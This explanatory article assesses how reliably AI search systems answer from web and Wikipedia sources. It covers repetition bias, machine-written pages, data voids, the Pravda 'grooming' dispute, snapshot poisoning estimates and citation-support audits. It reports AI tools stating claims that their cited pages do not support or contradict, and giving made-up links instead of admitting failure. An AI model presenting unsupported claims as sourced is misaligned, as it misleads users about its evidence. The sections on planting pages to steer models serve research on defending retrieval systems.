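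Copying is common on the web, as the many matches between Sphere and Wikipedia suggest, so a program can easily count one article several times.

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could outweigh its source. They gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users. When two users supported the same claim in separate tables, the average source preference shifted by 33.9 points and every model favored the users' claim. When both users were listed above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favored the agency's claim. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text, since one user repeating a claim had almost as much effect as two users making it separately.

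Telling the models that simple repetition shouldn't count reduced the effect but, in most cases, did not restore their original preferences. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a current search agent may do better.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and added a prompt about credibility. In a test that set a government agency against repeated text with no source, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. It also weakened the model's preference for the agency when nothing was repeated, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

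A program can delete duplicate text before the model reads it. This is easy with identical tables but harder on the web, where copies can differ by a few words and two independent reports may share a quotation. Such a filter can remove independent evidence, as Piktus and colleagues' filter for text matching Wikipedia must have done.

### Machine-written pages

In August 2026, about 24% of the web pages that a crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from crawls going back to 2019. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

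Such estimates have to allow for the detector's mistakes. If a detector catches a share s of AI text and wrongly flags a share f of human text, the true share p is

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with different error rates for different kinds of pages.

Search engines do not return a random sample of the web, so in *Synthetic Sources?* Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined the pages that four AI search services cited when answering 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the readable sources as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

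The true share is probably higher than 16%. In a test, the detector recognized all 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites known for AI content. With f at zero and s at 69%, the formula gives a corrected share of about 23%. This correction assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't confirm.

AI-generated text isn't necessarily false, and neither study measured how often it was false. But many pages may repeat one model's mistake in different words, which a filter for duplicates would miss. Models may also give AI-generated pages more weight. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research by Tan and colleagues, which found that models given conflicting texts tended to favour the machine-written one.

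Limiting a search to well-known websites reduces exposure to AI text. In Visokay and colleagues' sample, 11.6% of pages on the most widely linked sites had AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. But the most widely linked sites hold only 2.7% of all pages. They also include publishing platforms such as Wix, so a page on a well-known site wasn't necessarily written with care.

The citations that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected show a similar trade-off. The 25 most cited websites, which include Wikipedia and many government sites, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Limiting a search to these sites would avoid nearly all the AI text that the detector found, but it would also exclude the sites that received the other 76.2% of citations. Those include small businesses, local organizations and specialists, which are often the reason to search the web.

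### Data voids and planted pages

A data void is a topic with few reliable pages. False claims about a well-covered event have to compete with newspapers, government sites and fact-checkers. If the event is obscure or invented, there may be no competing pages, so a search engine returns the false ones. Someone can exploit this without breaking into the search engine or the model.

A single false page can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if it ranks first in the search results. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible but false article at the top of the results in an artificial web. Accuracy fell sharply for all six leading models tested, although they were free to read accurate pages. The models did little extra searching and remained too confident in their answers.

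### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Real chatbots did better in an experiment by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

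Six chatbots with web access refuted the false story about three quarters of the time on average. NPR then compared how often chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries above search results failed completely. A chatbot or AI summary counted as a complete failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. A search engine did if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

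The search engines had an easier test than the chatbots, because they could pass with a single accurate link that a user might never click. That makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. However, the engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their average failure rate, and NPR did not analyse any summaries from Yandex.

Of the three summary services, Google's refuted most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to refute most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. The test used 15 stories, which is too few to rank the services precisely.

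The chatbots and the search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages. ChatGPT, for example, noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Those sites may have caused some of the failures, or the failed questions may have had fewer reliable pages to cite.

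### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It described the network's method as "grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that models will absorb it in training or find it through search.

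Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in two countries, for 416 answers in total. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 34 answers (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. Four of those 34 used the network to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

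Part of the gap comes from which questions were asked and how the answers were counted. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, for not publishing all its questions, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But their 5% depends just as much on their choice of 13 questions, three of which concerned claims the press had already widely refuted.

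Nearly all the Pravda citations came from narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these citations and that there is little evidence of grooming. Their result makes it unlikely that the network has changed what chatbots say about well-known subjects. But it doesn't rule out manipulation, because publishing millions of articles is also a way to fill data voids. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting such voids.

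Blocking known propaganda sites helps only until the text appears elsewhere. The Decoder reports that, according to NewsGuard, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda network sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. A list of approved sites is harder to get around, but it leaves more questions unanswered, as Einarsson and colleagues' Icelandic archive did.

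Declining to answer is the safest response to a data void, and chatbots now do it less. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots spread false claims twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. During that year, companies gave their chatbots web access and also had them decline fewer questions, so the doubling can't be attributed to search alone. Both changes also made the chatbots more useful on other questions.

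### A false football player

An alleged fraud in Oregon shows how a data void can form around one person. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon (2026) charged a man with posing as a San Francisco 49ers player to defraud women of more than $1.3 million.

*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a man posted on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured 49ers player. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. The court document alleges that because of his posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real 49ers player. He also reportedly shared a screenshot of Google's AI summary describing him as one.

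Few people write pages to say that a private individual is not a football player, so a search for his name would mostly find his own claims. The team's official roster could have shown that he was not a player, but only if the program checked it and treated a missing name as evidence. Cross-checking his accounts against one another would have made the story look better supported, because he wrote all of them.

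### What goes wrong in Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers remove many false claims, but some errors remain. In 2005, the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article compared with three. Britannica disputed the method, and both works have changed greatly since then. Science articles may also be better than the average Wikipedia article.

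Wikipedia articles can also contradict each other. *WikiContradict*, a 2024 benchmark by Hou and colleagues, consists of 253 cases in which Wikipedia passages give conflicting answers. A model that uses only Wikipedia may still have to choose between two claims.

Bias can last for years in Wikipedia editions with few editors. In 2021, a report for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, concluded that a small group of administrators had slanted the Croatian edition toward nationalist views for about a decade. Short articles carry a similar risk on a smaller scale because few people watch them, and a one-paragraph biography has no other text that would expose a mistake.

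Volunteers and programs usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but some false articles survive. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) found that editors caught most hoax articles within a day, but about one in a hundred lasted more than a year.

The few false edits that survive for a long time matter most for a snapshot. Suppose 99 out of 100 false edits last ten minutes and one lasts a year. The average lifetime is then about 3.7 days, and the average determines how many false edits are present at any moment. More than 99% of the false edits in a snapshot would be year-long ones. The quick repair of ordinary vandalism is therefore weak evidence about the errors in a snapshot.

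An attacker can also time an edit so that it is live when a snapshot of Wikipedia is taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could get false text into about 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot if Wikipedia took no other precautions. Editors might repair the live articles within minutes, but every system that uses the snapshot would keep the false text until its developer installed a newer snapshot.

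Live search gets the repaired article when it opens the page, but it may also open the page during the few minutes when the article is wrong. Wikipedia was the most cited website in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, so its errors also affect web answers. A developer building a snapshot could use each article's latest version that had stood for at least a day. That would exclude most short-lived vandalism but keep long-lasting hoaxes, and it could leave out the newest facts in articles that editors change every few hours.

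## Do the cited pages support the answers?

The pages an answer links to often don't support all of its claims, even though the links make it look well founded. A large 2026 audit found no clear support in the cited pages for about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Tests with harder questions or stricter rules have found much higher rates.

A cited answer can go wrong in three separate ways. The claim may be false, the page may not support it, or the page may be unreliable. Suppose a model answers the question about *Breaking Bad* with 13, which is correct, but links to a page from the show's network that lists only the cast. The page is reliable but doesn't support the claim. If the model answers 12 and links to a fan site that also says 12, the page supports a false claim. If it answers 13 and links to an anonymous forum comment that says the same, the claim is true and supported,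 but few people would rely on the source.

The error rates with and without browsing measure how often answers are false, not whether a reader could confirm an answer by opening its links. An answer can also be false even when the cited page supports it, because the model may have copied the claim accurately from a planted page.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support:

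citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

A system needs to do well on both. If it linked every statement to every page on the web, its recall would be high, but nearly all its citations would be useless.

Suppose an answer about *Breaking Bad* has four sentences. The first gives the number of episodes and links to an episode guide that confirms it. The second gives the show's creator and network and links to two pages, one for each fact. The third gives the filming location but links to a page that doesn't mention it, and the fourth gives the final year without a link. The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations are useful, so citation precision is 75%. The creator and network pages both count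 as useful because the second sentence needs both for full support.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues had human judges check answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect this is because some engines copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but added irrelevant text. This pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only four engines, and AI search has changed a great deal since.

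### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The typical overview cited eight pages.

The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into single factual claims. The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims.

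| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction | Artemis II orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
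| Omitted | No mention | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The audit counted ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims as unsupported, and together they made up 11.0%. None of these labels measures whether a claim is true. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, but a reader couldn't confirm it from the cited pages.

The cited pages supported every claim in only 41.9% of the overviews. The overviews averaged 13 claims each, so if unsupported claims had been spread evenly, about 22% of overviews would have had full support. This suggests that unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers, as factual errors do.

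Two people checked the model's labels on 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model's label was too favorable. They agreed with all 20 "omitted" labels, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 14%. The model also missed about 17% of the facts when it split up the overviews, so the audit has no results for those facts.

The method is more lenient than citation recall in one respect. A claim passed if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even if Google attached a different link to that sentence. A reader who clicked only the nearest link would probably find support less often.

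### Why most unsupported claims were omissions

Claims missing from every cited page were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. A claim can be missing because the model added a correct detail from memory or from a page it read but didn't cite. To contradict a cited page, the model has to misread or ignore it.

Some claims were counted as omitted from the cited pages because the researchers didn't collect text from sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which supplied about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true share is probably between the two figures.

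Pages that change quickly caused a similar problem. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because many of the queries were about the weather. The temperature on a forecast page had often changed by the time the program saved the page, so a claim looked unsupported even if it had been accurate when Google made it.

Contradictions are less common but more worrying, because the summary cites a page that disagrees with it and the reader has no reason to suspect this. Few readers will open the page and find out. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

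### Credible sources and unsupported claims

The overviews generally cited credible sites. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites and gives Reuters 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page results from the same searches. Part of this difference arose because social media and other sites with user-written content supplied about half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations.

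The comparison changed when the researchers gave much more weight to the highest-ranked results, which people click most. The first page then scored slightly higher than the overviews, 0.744 compared with 0.728. Many pages had no score, including about half of those on the first page.

On average, 29.8% of the sites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of Google's results. These sites were no less credible than the others, but their absence shows that Google chooses sources for its overviews differently from how it chooses the results it displays. A developer who buys Google's ranked results through a search API may therefore get different sources from those Google uses for its own answers.

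The audit found that a site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether the cited page supported the answer. A credibility score rates a whole site, while support depends on whether the model kept to what one page contains. A model can add an unsupported date when citing a Reuters report as easily as when citing a blog post. Restricting a system to trusted sites would therefore do little to stop the model from adding unsupported claims.

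### Much lower support on health questions

A second audit of AI Overviews found far less support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and used a program, HallOumi, to compare statements with the pages cited for them. After correction for the program's mistakes, the cited pages supported about 56.7% of the cited statements, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without any citation. Citation recall, which counts those as failures too, would be about 40%.

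In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

The subject of the questions doesn't explain the gap between the two audits. Health was the best-supported category in the audit of trending queries, at 94.8%, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews. The health questions in the later audit were much harder, averaging 44 words, and many described a patient's situation in detail. The later audit also judged whole statements, which can fail because of one missing detail, and it compared each with only the pages cited for it. HallOumi found fewer statements supported than human coders did, but the coders still found support for only 67 of 100 sample statements.

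Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against lists of points written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher, and those with no citations did about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that Google's model may answer largely from its weights, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, but they couldn't test either explanation.

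This result is weaker evidence about the overviews' truth than it appears, because 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for leaving out something the physicians wanted, and only 11% were for stating something wrong. A short overview can score badly even if it is true and fully supported.

### Correct answers with unsupported details

An AI Overview can answer a question correctly and still make claims that its sources don't support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis that the AI company Oumi did for the *New York Times*, using short factual questions from SimpleQA. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% had the right answer, but this includes 52% that also made at least one claim the sources didn't back up. Only 39% of all the overviews had both the right answer and support for every claim.

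Here, the cited pages supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews, compared with roughly half in incorrect ones. An unsupported claim was still a poor sign of a wrong answer, because most overviews that contained one had answered the question correctly.

Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would have failed. This makes the test stricter than the audit of trending queries and is one reason only 67% of all claims passed.

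Support was worse with a newer model. On 158 questions that Oumi could test with both versions, correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% of all answers, which is a rise from about 42% to 60% of the correct ones.

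### Tests by journalists

An older, often quoted test found that AI search tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, but it covered only the narrow task of identifying the source of a news excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

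The 60% figure is how often the tools failed to trace a quotation to its source. A tool could fail by linking to another site's copy of the article, even if everything it wrote about the news was true. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, which made an exact match harder. The test contained no ordinary factual questions, so it can't show how often the tools get those wrong.

The study also doesn't show that ordinary search is more accurate, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its top three results. But it did show that the tools rarely reported when they couldn't find an article, and that some gave made-up links.

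The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC later ran a broader test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They rated more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

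AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The 45% includes accurate answers with misleading attributions, so it is not a rate of false answers either. The public broadcasters that did the evaluation also have an interest in how AI companies use and credit their work, although they published their criteria. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% and 31% figures in July 2026, but those figures describe the assistants of 2025.

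### WikiChat, a chatbot that used only Wikipedia

Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, tried to keep unsupported claims out of answers by checking each claim against Wikipedia before the user saw it. Their system searched a snapshot of English Wikipedia from April 2023 and summarized the relevant passages. Separately, it had GPT-4 draft a reply from memory, split the draft into claims and looked for evidence for each. It discarded any claim that the evidence didn't support, then wrote its answer from the remaining claims and the summaries. If nothing remained, it replied that it wasn't sure.

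Human judges found support in Wikipedia for 97.3% of WikiChat's claims in simulated conversations, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4 alone. On little-read subjects, the figures were 94.6% and 56.0%. In conversations with real users about recent topics, they were 97.9% and 42.9%.

These percentages measure how often Wikipedia supported the claims, although the paper calls them factual accuracy. Semnani and colleagues assumed that Wikipedia was correct, so a claim copied from a hoax article would have counted as accurate. A true claim from GPT-4 would have counted as inaccurate if Wikipedia didn't cover it, so GPT-4's real accuracy was probably higher than 66.1%.

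WikiChat also couldn't answer questions when Wikipedia lacked the information. Six users complained that it didn't answer some of their requests directly, and the researchers confirmed that Wikipedia didn't have what they wanted. The checks also made WikiChat slower and more expensive than GPT-4 alone. A reply took 26.6 seconds on average instead of 5.8, and each claim cost about 20 cents instead of less than one cent. The researchers tested the system only in English.

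The gap between WikiChat's 97.3% and the 89% for trending queries on Google can't be credited to Wikipedia, because the questions, models and judges all differed and WikiChat removed unsupported claims before answering. Atlas, an older system that used the same Wikipedia snapshot without this check, reached 88.8%. WikiChat reached only 89.2% when it ran on GPT-3.5. The model and the checking method therefore affect the score a lot even when the source stays the same, and a developer could apply the same checks to web pages.

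### Is a single source easier to check?

A Wikipedia snapshot should make support easier to check, because it avoids several of the problems in the Google audits. Its text doesn't change between the answer and the check, and no page requires a subscription or a login. A person can also search all of it for evidence that the retriever missed, as Semnani and colleagues did before recording a claim as unsupported.

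Many Wikipedia snapshots leave out tables and summary boxes, so the stored text can fail to support a claim that appears in the live article. A link to the live article may also lead to a newer version than the one the model read. To check whether the article itself is right, a reader still has to follow its footnotes, many of which lead back to the web.

No controlled comparison of the two sources seems to exist. Such a comparison would give the same model the same questions, once with web results and once with a Wikipedia snapshot, and have the same judges check every claim under the same rules. It would also save each web page as the model read it and record how long the judges needed for each claim. Both sources would have to be able to answer the questions, or the Wikipedia system could score well by declining the hard ones.

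## Can a fixed web collection replace a live search engine?

A fixed web collection can replace a live search engine for exam questions and controlled experiments, but there is no good evidence yet that it can do so for recent or obscure facts. Such a collection is a saved set of web pages, usually with books, papers and other text added, that doesn't change between searches. Like a Wikipedia snapshot, it lets a researcher check exactly what text was available to a model, but it covers many more subjects.

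### What a million searches cost

An agent that answers 100,000 questions with ten searches each makes a million searches. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* lists a price of $5 per 1,000 queries for existing customers, so those searches would cost $5,000. Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* lists $14 per 1,000 transactions. Parallel (2026), which sells search to developers of AI agents, advertises $1 per 1,000 requests, and Searlo's *Google Custom Search JSON API is closed to new customers* advertises Google results at $0.30 per 1,000. Yan and colleagues, who trained an agent on live Google results, reported a price of $0.50 per 1,000.

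| Service | Per 1,000 searches | One million searches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $14 | $14,000 |
| Google | $5 | $5,000 |
| Parallel | $1 | $1,000 |
| Google results, as Yan and colleagues bought them | $0.50 | $500 |
| Searlo | $0.30 | $300 |

Ten searches is a low estimate for hard questions. GPT-5 made about 22 per question in *BrowseComp-Plus*, and at that rate every total in the table would more than double. The fees also leave out the cost of having the model read the results, which a developer pays with any source. In the same test, each search returned up to five extracts of 512 tokens, so a million searches could return up to 2.6 billion tokens.

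A fixed collection has no fee per search, but it needs a computer with a lot of memory. If that computer rented for $4 an hour and handled one search per second, a million searches would take 278 hours and cost about $1,100. On these assumptions, using a fixed collection costs less than using Google or Microsoft, but not less than using the resellers. Control over its contents is therefore a stronger reason to build a fixed collection than saving money.

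### Delay and changing results

A single search is fast with either source. Parallel advertises a delay of about 700 milliseconds for live web search, and Lyu and colleagues report less than a second for CompactDS, their fixed collection. At Parallel's advertised speed, ten searches in a row would add about seven seconds to an answer. But a fixed collection already contains the text of its pages, so a program doesn't have to download them. Yan and colleagues found local search about 13 times faster during training.

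Daily limits can delay a large job much more. Google allows 10,000 queries a day, so a million searches would take 100 days. Microsoft allows a million transactions a day.

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CMASS* that a live engine's results change between runs, so an agent's score can change even if the agent stays the same. Saving the results of the first run solves only part of the problem, because a new agent will write queries that have no saved results.

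Even a fixed collection may give different results if its index is rebuilt. Lyu and colleagues warn of this for CompactDS, whose index finds the nearest passages approximately. To get identical results, a researcher has to reuse the same index file or run an exact search, which takes far more memory.

### How Microsoft and Google withdrew their search APIs

Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025 and cut off existing customers, though some large ones may have kept access. According to PPC Land, developers had about 90 days to move after the announcement on 12 May. *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*, an article on the news site Thurrott, mentions reports that the search engine DuckDuckGo would be unaffected.

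Microsoft directed everyone else to Grounding with Bing. The old Bing Search APIs returned a raw list of results, which developers could filter, re-rank or give to any model. The replacement returns summaries, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft to Retire Bing Search APIs, Promote Azure AI Agents*. Microsoft sells it only as an add-on to some of its own products and doesn't let other programs use the output directly. Developers also have to show users the cited sites and a link to the Bing search. These terms make the service a poor fit for research, such as comparing two companies' models on the same ten pages.

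The replacement first cost $35 per 1,000 transactions, which PPC Land reported as 40% to 483% more than the old service. Those percentages imply old prices of $6 to $25, so its current price of $14 is within the old range. The replacement still does not provide raw results.

Google no longer accepts new customers for its Custom Search JSON API and will shut it down on 1 January 2027. At 10,000 queries a day, the million-search job takes 100 days, so a customer would have to start it by 23 September 2026 to finish before the shutdown. In January 2026, Google also limited new search engines on its developer service to at most 50 chosen websites. The *Custom Search JSON API Additional Terms of Service* lets Google change fees with 90 days' notice.

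Google still offers search over its whole index, but developers have to apply for it. *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* (heise online) reports that Google publishes no price and that applicants must wait for a quote.

WebGPT searched Bing, while Lazaridou and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used Google's Custom Search API. Because of these closures, from January 2027 nobody will be able to rerun any of those experiments through the original service.

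### The dispute over resold Google results

Developers can still buy Google's results from other companies, but Google has gone to court to stop one of them, SerpApi. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) describes how SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results to customers such as Nvidia and Perplexity. Google sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work.

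On 20 July 2026, a federal judge permanently dismissed Google's claim over ordinary search results. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google had not plausibly alleged that its system for blocking scrapers had the authority of the copyright owners whose content appears in the results. Most of that content belongs to other people, so Google's ownership of the blocking system wasn't enough.

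*Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google tried again in August with a complaint that added content licensing terms. The judge dismissed what remained of the case on 9 November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the court gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint again.

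The rulings reduce the legal risk of buying resold search results. But buyers still depend on Google, which can improve its technical defenses without winning a lawsuit.

### How CompactDS fits in one computer's memory

Lyu and colleagues built CompactDS as an alternative that researchers can run themselves. It has 380 billion words from 639 million documents. For the web part, they started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept those that passed several quality filters, including one for educational value. This reduced the web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion. The rest includes educational text from PDFs, scientific papers, mathematics, code, books, forum posts and two copies of Wikipedia.

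They cut the documents into about 1.9 billion passages of 256 words. With 768 four-byte numbers per passage, as in DPR, the vectors would take up

1.9 billion × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 5.8 terabytes

(The paper prints 5.4 terabytes.) This is about 90 times the size of DPR's Wikipedia vectors and far too large for an ordinary server's memory.

CompactDS therefore searches in two stages. The first uses compressed vectors, which fit in memory. A program cuts each vector's 768 numbers into 256 pieces of three numbers, then replaces each piece with a short code for the most similar entry in a stored list. If each code takes one byte, a passage needs 256 bytes instead of 3,072. For the exact count of 1.85 billion passages, that comes to

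1.85 billion × 256 bytes ≈ 474 gigabytes

which is close to the 456 gigabytes that Lyu and colleagues report. To save time, the index also groups similar vectors into clusters, and the program searches only the clusters nearest to the question.

Compression makes the search less accurate. In tests on two parts of the collection, the compressed search found 80% and 82% of the top ten passages that an exact search would have returned.

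The second stage takes up to 1,000 candidates from the first, reads their full vectors from disk and calculates exact scores. These vectors come from a larger model, GritLM-7B, and have 4,096 numbers each. At four bytes per number, they would fill about 30 terabytes of disk, so the memory figure greatly understates the hardware the system needs. Recomputing the candidates' vectors for every search would avoid this storage but be slower.

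The second stage helps mainly because GritLM-7B is a better model than the original retriever. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.8% on the researchers' benchmarks with compressed search alone, 53.6% when the second stage used exact scores from the original retriever, and 55.1% when it used exact scores from GritLM-7B. A smaller, 125-gigabyte version of the index still reached 54.1%.

MassiveDS, an earlier open collection, had no such compression and needed more than 12 terabytes of memory to avoid searches that took several minutes. CompactDS uses about 4% as much memory, and with compressed search alone it scored higher in three of the four subject groups of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. MassiveDS scored higher in the humanities, 81.7% to 76.7%, but the table may list its humanities and social science scores in the wrong order.

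### CompactDS compared with Google and Wikipedia

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B scored without retrieval, with Google, and with CompactDS. AGI Eval contains questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT, and earlier sections introduced the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Google | CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 42.8% | 53.1% |
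| AGI Eval | 56.2% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| MATH | 46.9% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 31.9% | 32.4% |
| Average | 48.3% | 51.3% | 55.1% |

More than half of CompactDS's total lead over Google comes from MMLU Pro. Google was ahead by about six of 800 questions on AGI Eval, and the two scored almost the same on GPQA.

With the Wikipedia snapshot that DPR used, the average was 49.0%, barely better than without retrieval. That test used compressed search and three passages. CompactDS reached 52.2% with the same settings and 55.1% with its full system and ten passages. Its broader contents therefore account for about 3 points of the 6-point difference between 49.0% and 55.1%, and better retrieval and more passages account for the rest.

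CompactDS beat Google even when it gave the model less text. With three passages instead of ten, the full CompactDS system still averaged 54.1%, although its passages were half as long as Google's. The average with Google stayed at 51.3% when the model received ten passages instead of three.

The added educational and scientific text seems to have been important. With compressed search and three passages, the filtered pages from a saved web crawl averaged 50.0% on their own, which was not enough to match Google's average, even on exam questions. The mathematics alone averaged 51.6%, and the educational text alone averaged 51.3%. On MMLU Pro, the educational text alone reached 47.4%, well above Google's 42.8%.

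With the stronger reasoning model QwQ 32B, the gap nearly disappeared. CompactDS matched Google's 63.1% on the harder GPQA questions. It scored 93.2% on the 500 competition mathematics problems, coming within four problems of Google. But Lyu and colleagues didn't test QwQ on MMLU Pro, where CompactDS had its largest lead, so the near-tie may be due as much to the choice of benchmarks as to the stronger model.

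None of these results carries over directly to factual lookup. Many different passages might help with an exam question, because a passage can explain a method or a similar problem, but a question about someone's birthplace needs a page that gives the birthplace. Sphere, for example, did badly on obscure facts despite its size.

### What held Google back

The problems described earlier with long queries, blocked pages and text extraction may have lowered Google's score. Lyu and colleagues also took only ten results per question because of the price and daily limit.

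The researchers also filtered copies of the test questions out of Google's results more strictly than out of CompactDS. The stricter filtering can't explain most of the gap on MMLU Pro, where Google scored 46.4% even without the filter.

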